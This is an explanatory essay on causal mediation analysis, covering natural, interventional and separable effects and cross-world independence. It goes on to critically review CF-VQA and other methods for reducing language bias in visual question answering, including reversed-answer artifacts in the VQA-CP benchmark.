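1. Y(x, m) ⊥ X | C. Apart from C, nothing confounds the cause and the outcome.
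2. M_x ⊥ X | C. Apart from C, nothing confounds the cause and the mediator.
3. Y(x, m) ⊥ M | X = x, C. Among cases with the same X and C, nothing confounds the mediator and the outcome.
4. Y(x, m) ⊥ M_x* | C. The mediator value that a person would have under x* carries no information about how that person would respond to x together with any given m.

Two further technical requirements are that setting a variable to a value has the same result as the variable taking that value by itself, and that every relevant value of the mediator occurs under both values of X at each level of C.

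Randomizing X guarantees the first two conditions. Randomizing M as well guarantees the third, but it also removes the effect of X on M, which is one of the two effects that make up an indirect effect. No randomization guarantees the fourth, which statisticians call cross-world independence. It concerns two variables that nobody can observe together, because one belongs to a world in which X is x and the other to a world in which X is x*.

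Whether the fourth condition must be assumed separately depends on how one interprets the causal graph. In Pearl's interpretation, each variable has its own background factors, and these are independent unless the graph shows otherwise. M_x* then depends only on x* and M's background factors U_M, and Y(x, m) depends only on x, m and Y's background factors U_Y. If U_M and U_Y are independent, so are the two counterfactuals. Robins interprets the same graph as a set of claims about one world at a time, which implies the first three conditions but not the fourth.

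Pearl also shows that the usual list is stricter than necessary. The characteristics in C need not precede the treatment, as long as the treatment does not affect them, and researchers can sometimes adjust for different characteristics in different parts of the graph. In practice, few researchers consider these conditions. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart, 2019) looked at articles with a mediation analysis in leading psychology and psychiatry journals from 2013 to 2018 and found that fewer than 4 percent used causal methods.

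### The mediation formula

Suppose that all the conditions hold without any adjustment for C. We can then replace the nested counterfactual with quantities from ordinary data in three steps:

E[Y(x, M_x*)] = Σ_m E[Y(x, m) | M_x* = m] P(M_x* = m)

= Σ_m E[Y(x, m)] P(M_x* = m)

= Σ_m E(Y | x, m) P(m | x*)

E stands for an average, and Σ_m for a sum over all values of the mediator. The first line groups people by the mediator value they would have under x* and averages over the groups. The second line drops "given M_x* = m", which requires cross-world independence. The third line uses the other conditions to replace quantities defined by an intervention with quantities computed from the data.

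The average outcome under x* is Σ_m E(Y | x*, m) P(m | x*). Subtracting it gives Pearl's mediation formula:

NDE = Σ_m [E(Y | x, m) − E(Y | x*, m)] P(m | x*)

This is the weighted average of CDEs from the school example, written for any number of mediator levels. The same reasoning gives the two indirect effects:

NIE = Σ_m E(Y | x*, m) [P(m | x) − P(m | x*)]

TIE = Σ_m E(Y | x, m) [P(m | x) − P(m | x*)]

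If C is needed, we apply the formula within each level of C and average the results over the population.

Peña (2023), in *Alternative Measures of Direct and Indirect Effects*, objects to the natural indirect effect (NIE) because it holds X at a chosen value, x*, in the outcome equation. In his view, this fixes the direct path at that value rather than switching it off. His measure instead averages over the values that X takes in the population. For the school's figures, it is close to the NIE of 0.035 if almost nobody attends the programme, close to the TIE of 0.14 if almost everybody does, and in between otherwise. It needs no reference value in the outcome equation, but it changes with enrolment even if the programme and the students stay the same.

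### When the cause affects a common cause of mediator and outcome

The mediation formula also fails if X affects another variable that affects both M and Y. Miles's example comes from an HIV treatment programme in Nigeria. X is the choice between two drug regimens, M is how faithfully patients take their pills, and Y is whether the treatment fails to suppress the virus. One regimen may be more toxic than the other, and toxicity can make patients skip pills and can also affect the outcome in other ways. If researchers ignore toxicity, it confounds M and Y, but if they adjust for it like any other characteristic, they remove part of the effect of X.

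Call the troublesome variable L. Written out in full, the nested counterfactual is

Y(x, L_x, M(x*, L_x*))

The outcome depends on L_x, the value L would take under x, while the mediator depends on L_x*, the value L would take under x*. To compute the average, we need the joint distribution of L_x and L_x* in the same person, which we cannot learn from data. Assuming independent background factors does not help, because L_x and L_x* share the same ones.

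*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) contains a proof that uses two models that give the same results in every experiment but have different effects. The models can be described as two schools in which the programme affects motivation (L). Students do homework (M) exactly when they are motivated. Anyone who is motivated or does homework passes, and half of the others pass by luck.

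| Students | School A, without → with programme | School B, without → with programme |
|---|---|---|
| First third | motivated → unmotivated | motivated → motivated |
| Second third | unmotivated → motivated | unmotivated → motivated |
| Last third | unmotivated → motivated | unmotivated → unmotivated |

In both schools, the programme raises the share of motivated students from 1/3 to 2/3 and the pass rate from 2/3 to 5/6. To compute the NIE, we leave each student's motivation as it would be without the programme, but give them the homework they would do with the programme. In school A, every student then has either motivation or homework, so everyone passes and the NIE is 1/3. In school B, a third of the students have neither and half of them fail, so the NIE is 1/6. No experiment on the programme, motivation or homework would distinguish the schools.

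### Effects along chosen paths

A graph with more than one intermediate variable has several routes from X to Y, and we may want the effect along only some of them. Pearl's 2001 paper defines such path-specific effects by choosing which arrows are active. An inactive arrow carries the value its tail variable would have under x*. An active arrow carries the value its tail variable gets when we set X to x and let the change spread only along active arrows. The effect is the difference between the outcome computed this way and the outcome under x*. For the NDE only the arrow X → Y is active, and for the NIE every arrow except that one is active.

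Avin and colleagues illustrate this with AZT, an AIDS drug. In their graph, AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all affect survival directly, but headaches do not.

Researchers can use experiments to compute the effect AZT would have on survival if patients took painkillers as they would without AZT. Headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so deactivating the arrow from painkillers to survival is the same as deactivating the arrow from AZT to headaches. No experiment can determine the corresponding effect for antibiotics, because pneumonia both affects survival directly and determines antibiotic use. It would have to affect survival as it would with AZT, but determine antibiotic use as it would without AZT.

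Avin and colleagues call a variable like pneumonia a recanting witness, because it would have to pass on one value along one route and a different value along another. A recanting witness is a variable other than X that an active path from X reaches, and from which both an active path and an inactive path lead to Y. Experiments cannot determine the path-specific effect if the graph contains such a variable, but they can if it contains none and has no hidden common causes. So every effect researchers can compute in a graph without hidden common causes amounts to switching arrows that leave X itself. This result is for graphs in general, and the effect can still be computable despite a recanting witness under particular equations, such as those of linear models.

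### The dispute over cross-world independence

In *Mediation misgivings*, Naimi, Kaufman and MacLehose (2014) argue against natural effects on public health grounds. A natural effect combines two states that can never occur together, and estimating it requires assuming an independence between those states that cannot be tested with data. They also argue that no policy corresponds to a natural effect. For example, women on hormone replacement therapy see doctors more often and have more mammograms, so doctors find more of their breast cancers. A health service can offer mammograms to any group, but it cannot arrange for women who are not on the therapy to have exactly the mammograms they would have had on it. Naimi and colleagues therefore recommend CDEs, which describe the effects of something a health service could do.

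Pearl accepts that the assumptions are untestable, but considers them closely related to the "no common causes" assumptions that researchers routinely make. On policy, he can cite cases like the drug maker who wants to remove a side effect. Naimi and colleagues reply that whenever someone specifies how to disable an arrow, they add a new variable on the route, and fixing that variable gives a controlled direct effect (CDE) in a larger graph.

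Robins and colleagues imagine a river-blindness trial that is a good test of the argument. Participants get ivermectin by lottery and have access to a clinic. People outside the trial have no clinic and choose for themselves whether to take the drug. Some people are more inclined than others to accept medical care. Outside the trial, this inclination affects only who takes the drug. Inside the trial, it affects eyesight, because it determines who uses the clinic. The drug and eyesight are therefore unconfounded within each group, and the data give correct controlled direct effects. But cross-world independence is false, because the people who would buy the drug outside the trial are the ones who would use the clinic inside it.

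We can add invented numbers. Half the people are inclined to accept care, and outside the trial exactly that half takes ivermectin. Only the inclined half uses the clinic, which prevents all damage to its patients' eyesight. Without the clinic, eyesight deteriorates in 30 percent of people who take the drug and 20 percent of people who do not.

If people had the clinic but made their own choices about the drug, the inclined half would suffer no damage and the other half would have a 20 percent risk, for an average of 10 percent. The average without the clinic is 25 percent, so the NDE is a reduction of 15 percentage points. The mediation formula uses the trial's averages, 15 percent with the drug and 20 percent without it. Weighted equally, they give 17.5 percent, a reduction of only 7.5 points. The formula misses half the benefit, and the researchers could not detect the error from either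 dataset.

Defenders of Pearl's view can reply that inclination belongs in the graph because it is a common cause of drug use and eyesight, and that a researcher who includes it will see that the condition fails. This is right, and it means that the judgement required is a familiar one. But no study would correct a mistake here, whereas a researcher who worries about ordinary confounding of M and Y can, at least in principle, randomize M and find out. The statistical tests in *Testing identification in mediation and dynamic treatment models* (2024) can catch some violations of the identifying conditions, but not those that concern only counterfactual values.

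Researchers still use natural effects widely. *Evaluating causal indirect effects when mediators are left-censored by assay limit* (2026) defends them as descriptive quantities while granting that no experimental design can guarantee the assumption. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish analyses that try to explain an effect from those that try to predict the result of an intervention. Naimi and colleagues' policy objection applies most strongly to analyses that try to predict, but the missing evidence is a problem for both.

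### Alternatives, and what each gives up

Controlled direct effects avoid the cross-world assumption, but they have no matching indirect effect. Bounds also avoid it, but they give a range instead of a single number. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) extends this approach to two mediators in sequence. The range can be too wide to be very informative, as in the school example, but a plausible restriction, such as assuming that homework never makes a student fail, narrows it.

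**Interventional effects** are defined by replacing each person's own mediator value with a random draw. Let G_x be a value drawn from the distribution of M_x among people with the same C. The interventional indirect effect is the average of Y(x, G_x) − Y(x, G_x*). Because the draw is random, it is independent of how the person would respond, so cross-world independence is not needed. Researchers can compute the effect even if X affects a common cause of M and Y, as long as they have measured that common cause. When the four conditions above hold, the interventional indirect effect equals the average TIE.

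When they do not hold, the interventional effect may not measure mediation at all. Miles proposes as a minimum standard that an indirect effect should be zero if nobody in the population has one. Interventional effects do not meet this standard. Suppose half of a school's students would pass if they did homework, but never do any, with or without the programme. The other half do homework exactly when they are in the programme, but fail whether or not they do it. The programme changes no one's result through homework, but it raises the share of students who do homework from 0 to 1/2. If we assign homework at random at those two rates, the first half of the students pass half the time at the higher rate and never at the lower one. The interventional indirect effect is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25, although no student has a mediated effect.

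If the school could sort the students into the two groups beforehand, it could draw homework separately within each group, and the effect would be zero. In Miles's proof, the groups differ visibly only in a variable that X affects, so sorting beforehand is impossible. His construction can get arbitrarily close to 0.25 while meeting the conditions for computing the interventional effect.

VanderWeele and the statistician Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen had anticipated such cases and called them extremely unusual, because they require the people whose mediator responds to X to be entirely different from those whose outcome responds to the mediator. Miles answers that ruling out such cases is an extra assumption and fixes only part of the problem. If the two groups must overlap, a nonzero interventional effect does show that someone has a mediated effect. But the interventional effect can still have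 the wrong sign, even if the mediated effect has the same direction in everyone who has one. The problem arises only when X and M interact.

Interventional effects also don't generally add up to the ordinary total effect. *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) cites both faults as reasons to look for a different kind of intervention. Interventional effects compare two policies that assign mediator values at random. That may be the right comparison for research on health disparities, where one can ask how far a gap would shrink if a disadvantaged group had the same distribution of, say, access to care as an advantaged one, but it doesn't explain what happened to any particular person.

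Robins and Richardson introduced **separable effects**, which divide the cause instead of intervening on the mediator. Suppose the drug that causes headaches is a pill with two ingredients, one that fights the disease and one that causes the headaches. The counterpart of Y(x, M_x*) is then the outcome of a patient who takes only the first ingredient. A company could make that pill and test it in a trial, so an experiment could refute a claim about this outcome. If each ingredient acts only along its own route, and the usual single-world conditions hold, the same mediation formula gives the answer from existing data.

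This approach requires that the cause has such parts, or at least that someone can describe them well enough to build them. It also changes the question from what the mediator did to what each part does. Robins and colleagues prove that the two approaches remain closely linked in Pearl's models unless there is a recanting witness.

*Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti, 2006) defines these effects without counterfactuals. It compares regimes, which are rules for how X and M get their values. The natural direct effect is the difference in average outcome between two values of X when M is drawn from its distribution under x* in both cases. In a placebo trial, for example, every participant gets an identical tablet, so the psychological effect of being treated arises in the same way for everyone. For the definition to make sense, drawing M from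 its usual distribution must give the same outcome as leaving M alone. Because the framework covers only averages under different regimes, it can't answer a question about one person, such as Joe's question about his own exam.

### When the system is a program

Most of these difficulties come from the fact that a person lives only once. A program can run again. If M is a quantity that the program really computes, such as the output of one layer of a neural network, anyone with access to its internals can obtain Y(x, M_x*) directly:

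1. Run the program on the reference input x* and store the value of M.
2. Run it on the actual input x, with the same random numbers as before.
3. When the program has computed M, overwrite it with the stored value.
4. Let the program finish. The output is Y(x, M_x*).

The two ordinary runs give Y(x, M_x) and Y(x*, M_x*), and the opposite swap gives Y(x*, M_x). All the effects follow by subtraction, both for a single input and on average. Condition 4 is unnecessary because M_x* and Y(x, m) come from the same program with the same background factors, and both are recorded, so there is no need to guess how they are related.

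Recanting witnesses are also no longer an obstacle. If schools A and B were two simulations, we could take each simulated student, store their homework from a run with the programme, insert it into a run without the programme, and see who passes. This would give the NIEs of 1/3 and 1/6 directly. We can compute the effect along any set of paths in the same way, by passing one stored value to some parts of the program and a different one to others.

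The analyst still has to make some of the earlier choices, such as which reference value to use and where to count the interaction. The mediator M also has to be the quantity that the program later uses. If the program keeps a second copy of that information elsewhere, overwriting M does not change the copy, and the copy's influence counts as part of the direct effect.

The identification problem returns when the graph describes something outside the program. The developers of the depression detector from the first section, for example, can run it with the reference state in place of the speaker's gender and get an exact answer about the detector, but they can't observe how the speaker would have sounded as a man, or whether she would have been depressed. Training data raise a similar problem. Retraining a model on altered data is a real experiment, though an expensive one. But to decide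 what the data would have looked like if gender had not influenced diagnoses, developers have to assume a causal model of patients and doctors.

Concepts in a text are a harder case because they seem to be both inside and outside the program. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) distinguish three uses of causal graphs in explaining language models. In the first, the variables are internal components, which researchers can overwrite. In the second, facts about the world affect a text, and the text affects the model's prediction. For instance, an author's gender might influence how a review reads. Experts usually supply such a graph, and what the same author would otherwise have written is again a question about people. The third, which they propose, is a graph that runs from the text through the concepts the model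 perceives in it to the prediction.

To build such a graph for a medical classifier, Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues ask the language model to diagnose patients from short descriptions and then to propose concepts that separate the diagnoses, such as sensitivity to light. The model also labels each text with the diagnoses that each concept supports. Next, it rewrites the texts one concept at a time, and the method keeps a rewrite only if the intended concept changed correctly and no more than one or two others changed. An algorithm then infers the arrows from the original texts and the rewrites that were kept. They applied this method to three models and three tasks. The models used similar concepts on artificial patient descriptions but different ones on natural texts.

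The graphs may be useful summaries, but they don't give direct and indirect effects as overwriting a layer does. The method infers the arrows from data, and different graphs can fit the same data. It rules out a direct path from text to prediction in advance, so it can't reveal whether the model relies on something other than the listed concepts. It also allows cycles, which the definitions of natural effects exclude. No true graph is available for comparison, so the researchers check whether the causes found for each concept predict it better than other sets of concepts do, but better prediction doesn't show that those causes produce the concept.

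The main difficulty is that a concept in a text can only be changed by changing the words, and words carry more than one concept. In one of the paper's examples, a patient has a strong headache that gets worse in the light. In the rewritten text, the patient has had a strong headache since the morning. The rewrite removes the sensitivity to light, but it also adds when the pain began. If the diagnosis changes, the difference between the two runs is the exact effect of the new wording, but we can't tell how much of that effect came from removing the sensitivity to light.

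## Subtracting the direct path as bias: visual question answering

Visual question answering (VQA) means answering a question about a picture. If most bananas in the training pictures are yellow, a model can answer "yellow" to "What colour are the bananas?" without using the picture. It will usually be right, but it fails when the bananas are green. *Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) treats this shortcut as a direct effect of the question on the answer. Its method, CF-VQA, subtracts the direct effect from the total effect and chooses the answer with the largest remainder, the total indirect effect (TIE). Hu and colleagues' later correction for gender in depression detection follows the same pattern.

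A conference version of CF-VQA appeared in 2021. It was built on small networks that chose from about 3,000 fixed answers, so its scores are now out of date. Its experiments are still useful because they compare several ways of reading an answer from the same trained network.

The shortcut was a serious problem at the time. On the first large VQA dataset, answering "tennis" to every question about sport was right about 40 percent of the time, and answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" nearly 90 percent. The next version, VQA v2, paired each question with two similar pictures that required different answers. *RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) reports that even there, a model given only the question was right about 44 percent of the time.

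### A benchmark with different answers in training and testing

An ordinary test does not reveal the shortcut, because the common answers in the training data are also common in the test data. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) therefore rearranges the existing datasets. It groups questions with the same first few words and the same answer, then places each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. For example, "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong to one group if both answers are "white", and to another if both are "black". If the white group goes into training and the black group into the test, a model that has learned to answer "white" to these questions will get the test questions wrong.

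They called the result VQA-CP, for "changing priors", where a prior is how common each answer is for a given type of question. Agrawal and colleagues reasoned that a model that relies on the picture should recognise black even if "white" was the usual answer in training. Every model they tested did much worse on the new split. The strongest model's accuracy fell from 59.7 percent on VQA v2 to 36.3 percent on VQA-CP v2, the version used in the rest of this section.

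### Two methods that discard the question branch

CF-VQA builds on two earlier methods. Both add a component that sees only the question, use it during training and then throw it away.

RUBi, the method of Cadene and colleagues, multiplies the main network's score for each answer by a number between 0 and 1 from the question-only branch. For a question about the colour of bananas, that number is high for "yellow". If the bananas in the picture are yellow, the combined prediction is already nearly right and the main network has little to learn. In the paper's example, the loss, which measures the error that training tries to reduce, falls from 0.22 to 0.06. If the bananas are green, the branch pushes the prediction towards the wrong answer, so the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20 and the main network has to learn more from the picture.

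Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a model that knows only the type of question. They then train the main network together with it, using the combined score

log p + g · log b

where p is the main network's probability for an answer, b is the question-only model's probability, and g is a weight that the network learns to set for each example. This method is called Learned-Mixin. The network can escape the intended effect by setting g to zero, so a variant called Learned-Mixin+H adds a penalty that discourages this. Clark and colleagues acknowledged that they had chosen the variant's settings on the test set.

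Niu and colleagues objected that discarding the question branch also discards useful information. When a question asks what colour some bananas are, its wording biases the model towards "yellow", but it also rules out answers such as "tennis" and "yes". CF-VQA keeps the question branch when it answers and tries to remove only the bias.

### The graph

The causal graph has four variables: the question Q, the image V, the combined knowledge K that the network extracts from both, and the answer A. Arrows run from Q and V to K, from K to A, and directly from Q and V to A. Niu and colleagues call the effect along Q → A "language bias".

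Let Z(q, v, k) be the score that a candidate answer gets with question q, image v and the combined knowledge k that follows from them. Stars mark the reference values, which stand for missing input. The effects are then

TE = Z(q, v, k) − Z(q\*, v\*, k\*)

NDE = Z(q, v\*, k\*) − Z(q\*, v\*, k\*)

TIE = TE − NDE = Z(q, v, k) − Z(q, v\*, k\*)

The total effect (TE) includes the effects of both the question and the image, but the natural direct effect (NDE) includes only that of the question, so subtracting the NDE from the TE leaves the image's own direct path in the difference. Going from Z(q, v\*, k\*) to Z(q, v, k) restores the image as well as the combined knowledge. A model that answers "cat" whenever the image contains a cat would still do so after the subtraction, even though this is as much a shortcut as answering "yellow" whenever the question contains the word "bananas".

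### From the graph to an answer

CF-VQA builds the graph into the network, so every term can be computed:

1. Three branches score every candidate answer. The question branch gives z_q, the image branch gives z_v, and the branch that sees both gives z_k.
2. A fusion function h combines the three scores into one. The simpler version, SUM, is h = log σ(z_q + z_v + z_k), where σ is the logistic function. The other version, called Harmonic, multiplies σ(z_q), σ(z_v) and σ(z_k) to get a number P, and h = log(P/(1 + P)).
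3. Training adjusts the branches together. It penalises errors in the fused score, in the question branch and in the image branch. The combined branch has no penalty of its own, so it learns only through its contribution to the fused score.
4. A constant c stands in for a branch whose input is missing, because a network can't process a question or picture that isn't there. The same c applies to every answer, which amounts to a guess with equal probabilities. Training chooses c so that the probabilities from h(z_q, c, c) are as close as possible to those from the full score.
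5. The model gives the answer with the largest h(z_q, z_v, z_k) − h(z_q, c, c).

This invented example uses the SUM function with c = 0. The picture shows green bananas, and the image branch gives 0 for both answers.

| Answer | z_q | z_k | Full score | Score from the question alone | TIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 3 | 0 | log σ(3) = −0.049 | log σ(3) = −0.049 | 0 |
| green | 1 | 1 | log σ(2) = −0.127 | log σ(1) = −0.313 | 0.186 |

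"Yellow" has the higher full score, but that score comes entirely from the question. The picture raises the score for "green", so "green" has the larger TIE and the model answers "green".

### Why the total and not the natural indirect effect

The natural indirect effect (NIE) would also remove the direct path, but it sets the question to its reference value in the fusion function. Niu and colleagues prefer the TIE because it keeps the actual question, and so keeps the information that the answer should be a colour.

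They also showed that RUBi had been using the NIE without saying so. RUBi's fusion function is z_k · σ(z_q), and it has no separate image branch. Replacing z_q with c gives

NIE = z_k · σ(c) − c · σ(c)

Since c is the same for every answer, ranking answers by the NIE gives the same order as ranking them by z_k. RUBi also ranks answers by z_k, because only z_k remains once the question branch is removed. The same argument applies to Learned-Mixin. The argument depends on the uniform guess, since a different constant for each answer could change the order.

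With the question left in place, the effect becomes

TIE = z_k · σ(z_q) − c · σ(z_q) = (z_k − c) · σ(z_q)

To see the difference, suppose the combined branch gives "banana" a high score because the picture is full of bananas. The numbers are also invented, with c = 2.

| Answer | z_k (order of the NIE) | σ(z_q) | Full score | TIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| green | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
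| banana | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The full score is highest for "yellow", the NIE for "banana" and the TIE for "green". The TIE gives the behaviour Niu and colleagues wanted, in which the question rules out answers of the wrong kind but does not determine the colour.

Switching RUBi from the NIE to the TIE required a few lines of code and one extra parameter. Accuracy rose from 47.11 to 54.69 percent on VQA-CP v2 and fell from 61.16 to 60.53 percent on VQA v2. For Learned-Mixin, the switch requires a second constant. A well-chosen value would have raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 by more than 8 points, but training did not produce that value.

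The breakdown by type of question does not fit the explanation about useful context very well. RUBi's accuracy rose from 68.65 to 89.90 on yes/no questions and from 20.28 to 32.39 on questions answered with a number. On all other questions, including those about colours, it fell from 43.18 to 42.01. If the main benefit came from knowing what kind of answer the question calls for, these questions should have gained the most, since they have the most answers to rule out.

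### How much the subtraction added

Niu and colleagues got their best result with SUM fusion and the S-MRL base model. Accuracy on VQA-CP v2 rose from 38.46 to 55.05 percent, the highest at the time for a method that did not alter the training data. On VQA v2, accuracy fell from 63.10 to 60.94 percent.

The improvement has two sources, because CF-VQA changes both the training and the way the network answers. The scores below are for VQA-CP v2.

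| Method | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-MRL with ordinary training | 38.46 | 42.85 | 12.81 | 43.20 |
| Joint training, answer from the combined branch alone | 48.27 | 74.60 | 20.96 | 41.96 |
| Joint training, answer by TIE | 55.05 | 90.61 | 21.50 | 45.61 |

Joint training accounts for almost 10 of the 16.6 points if the network then answers from the combined branch alone, as in RUBi. Choosing answers by TIE adds nearly 7 more. The full fused score gains nothing from joint training. Niu and Zhang (2021) report in a follow-up, *Introspective Distillation for Robust Question Answering*, that it reaches only 37.10 percent. But on VQA v2 the full score beats TIE, 63.22 percent to 60.94.

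Most of the gain comes from yes/no questions. The reported scores imply that these make up about 29 percent of the test set, so the rise in their score from 42.85 to 90.61 contributes about 14 of the 16.6 points. The open questions make up more than half of the test set but contribute just over one point.

The direct path from image to answer, V → A, made little difference to these scores. When Niu and colleagues removed it from the graph and retrained the model, S-MRL with SUM fusion still reached 54.52 percent.

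### What counts as no input

The subtraction needs a score for a missing picture, and Niu and colleagues tried three ways to set it. The first was the uniform guess. The second, called "prior", set the constants to reflect how common each answer was in the training data. The third, called "random", learned a separate constant for each answer during training, without any constraint.

| Score for missing input | SUM, all | SUM, yes/no | SUM, number | Harmonic, all |
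|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 55.05 | 90.61 | 21.50 | 51.27 |
| Training prior | 38.06 | 41.43 | 14.90 | 46.29 |
| Unconstrained | 27.52 | 28.00 | 37.88 | 31.27 |

With SUM fusion, using the training prior eliminates the improvement, and using the unconstrained constants lowers accuracy to 11 points below the base model's. With Harmonic fusion, accuracy with the training prior is still higher than the base model's 38.46.

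These differences come from the constant, which plays no part in training the branches because their losses involve only questions and pictures that are present. A network with the same branches can therefore be right 55 percent or 28 percent of the time, depending on what we assume it would do without input. The constant also determines the answer in the invented RUBi example, where TIE picks "yellow" if c is below 1.75, "green" if c is between 1.75 and 3.75, and "banana" if c is higher.

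A VQA network never receives an empty question or an empty picture during training, so it is never in its reference state, whereas some students did stay out of the school programme. The size of the "language bias" therefore depends on a reference state that the researchers specified.

Niu and colleagues argued for the uniform guess because people with no information would guess wildly, and because a uniform guess gives a "safe" estimate of the direct effect. They cited the accuracies above as confirmation, but those come from the VQA-CP test set, so they show only which reference suits that test. Even there, the best reference depends on the type of question, since the unconstrained constants do much better on number questions.

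The value of the constant c also matters. If c is very large, the subtracted SUM score approaches 0 for every answer, and the correction disappears. Niu and colleagues say the same happens if c is very small, but they reach this conclusion by replacing all the subtracted scores with the same extremely negative number. Without that replacement, log σ(z_q + 2c) is close to z_q + 2c, which still differs between answers, so the correction subtracts almost all of the question's score.

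### Reversed answers

The large gain on yes/no questions may have nothing to do with the images. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that the answer frequencies in the training and test sets of VQA-CP are roughly the inverse of each other. If "yes" is the usual answer to one type of question in training, "no" is the usual answer in the test, so a method can do well by avoiding the usual training answer.

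To demonstrate this, they wrote a program that ignores the picture and guesses at random, favouring the answers that were rare in training for that type of question. It correctly answered 83.25 percent of yes/no questions and 49.30 percent of number questions, more than any published method they compared it with. It scored almost zero on the remaining questions, because they have too many possible answers. They also took an ordinary trained model and barred it from giving its first choice. Its accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 42.98 to 82.44 percent.

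Teney and colleagues found that common research practices hid the problem. Most researchers used the test set to choose their settings, which favours any setting that happens to reverse the training answers. They also measured ordinary performance by retraining on VQA v2, where "yes" and "no" are about equally common and there is little to reverse. Teney and colleagues recommended setting aside 8,000 questions from the VQA-CP training data, testing the same trained model on them, and concentrating on open questions, which are harder to guess.

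Their critique covers RUBi and Learned-Mixin but not CF-VQA. However, Niu and colleagues ran the recommended test and reported it in their supplement. The results for S-MRL with SUM fusion are below.

| Test | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP v2 test set, where familiar answers are usually wrong | 55.05 | 90.61 | 21.50 | 45.61 |
| Questions set aside from VQA-CP v2 training, where they are usually right | 57.86 | 66.24 | 44.98 | 53.38 |
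| VQA v2, after retraining | 60.94 | 81.13 | 43.86 | 50.11 |

Niu and colleagues concluded that CF-VQA is robust because it did better than some competing methods on the held-out questions, but its yes/no results suggest otherwise. The same trained model is right 91 percent of the time when the familiar answer is usually wrong, and 66 percent when it is usually right. We would not expect such a gap if the model were answering from the picture. The 91 percent is also well above the method's 81 percent on yes/no questions in VQA v2, where reversing the usual answer doesn't help. The most likely explanation is that much of the yes/no gain comes from tending to avoid the familiar answer.

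CF-VQA looks better with Harmonic fusion and a different base model, UpDn. It scored 49.74 percent on the VQA-CP test, ten points above UpDn alone, and 65.47 percent on the set-aside questions, where Teney and colleagues' ordinary UpDn model scored 64.73. Its yes/no accuracies on the two tests were also close, at 74.81 and 79.09 percent. This looks like a real improvement, but the subtraction that gives the TIE added less than two points of it on the VQA-CP test, where answering from the combined branch alone scored 47.97 percent. The subtraction added most with SUM fusion, where the signs of reversal are strongest.

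### Other evidence about the benchmark

Research on other methods also shows that a model can score higher on VQA-CP without making better use of the picture. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, studied two methods that train a model to attend to the parts of a picture that people consider relevant. Both raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 40 percent to between 48 and 49 percent. When they gave the methods irrelevant or randomly chosen parts instead, accuracy rose by the same amount. Accuracy on the training data fell in every case, so they concluded that the methods worked by making the model forget the usual answers. They also reached 48.9 percent by training the model to give every answer a score of zero on 1 percent of the data.

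Several of RUBi's developers later tested the method on shortcuts that occur naturally. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) searched VQA v2 for simple rules, such as answering "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the picture contains a racket. They then collected 63,298 questions for which every applicable rule gives the wrong answer. One is about the soccer field in the background of a picture that contains a racket. UpDn answered 33.91 percent of these questions correctly on its own, 32.25 percent with RUBi, and 34.26 percent with Learned-Mixin+H. Dancette and colleagues suggest that such methods may exploit the difference between VQA-CP's training and test sets.

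*Roses Are Red, Violets Are Blue... but Should VQA Expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) introduced a different benchmark, GQA-OOD, which compares accuracy on rare and common answers without reversing anything. According to the survey *Visual Question Answering* (2023), none of the bias-reduction techniques tested in the paper improved accuracy on rare answers. None of these three studies tested CF-VQA, so they count against the earlier benchmark and the methods that preceded CF-VQA more than against CF-VQA.

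### A partial reply

The closest thing to a reply from CF-VQA's developers is the follow-up by Niu and Zhang. They accept that many methods of this kind assume the test answers will be very different from those in training, or even reversed, and therefore lose accuracy on ordinary data.

To remedy this, they train a new model, the student, on both the correct answers from the training data and the TIE predictions of a trained CF-VQA model. For each training question, they compare how well CF-VQA's full score and its TIE fit the correct answer. If the full score fits much better, the question is probably one that a model can answer by habit, so the student learns more from the TIE. If the TIE fits better, the student learns more from the correct answer. After training, the student answers by itself, without any subtraction.

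With S-MRL, this raised accuracy on VQA v2 from 60.94 to 63.40 percent, slightly above the unmodified base model, and kept accuracy on the VQA-CP test at 55.17 percent. The loss on ordinary data was therefore avoidable, but the sign of reversal remained. On yes/no questions, the student scored 90.79 percent on the VQA-CP test and 66.81 percent on the set-aside questions, almost the same as CF-VQA.

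### The possible-worlds revision

Vosoughi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Cross Modality Bias in Visual Question Answering*, criticised CF-VQA for correcting the shortcut from the question but not the one from the picture. In one of their examples, the picture shows a woman and a cat, and the question is "Is she eating?" CF-VQA answers "cat" with great confidence. Since the question calls for yes or no, this also counts against the claim that the TIE preserves useful context.

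Their method, possible-worlds VQA (PW-VQA), starts from a different graph, which separates the correct answer from the model's predicted answer and treats the correct answer as a cause of both the question and the picture. The graph also adds a hidden common cause, the experience of the people who wrote the questions and answers, which affects what they ask and how they answer.

Vosoughi and colleagues say that their subtraction removes the influence of this hidden cause, because the subtracted term blocks the paths into the combined knowledge K. But subtracting that term leaves the contribution that comes through K, and in their graph the annotators' experience still influences K by affecting the question. The hidden cause also lies outside the network, so subtracting one of the network's outputs can't show what the data would have looked like without it.

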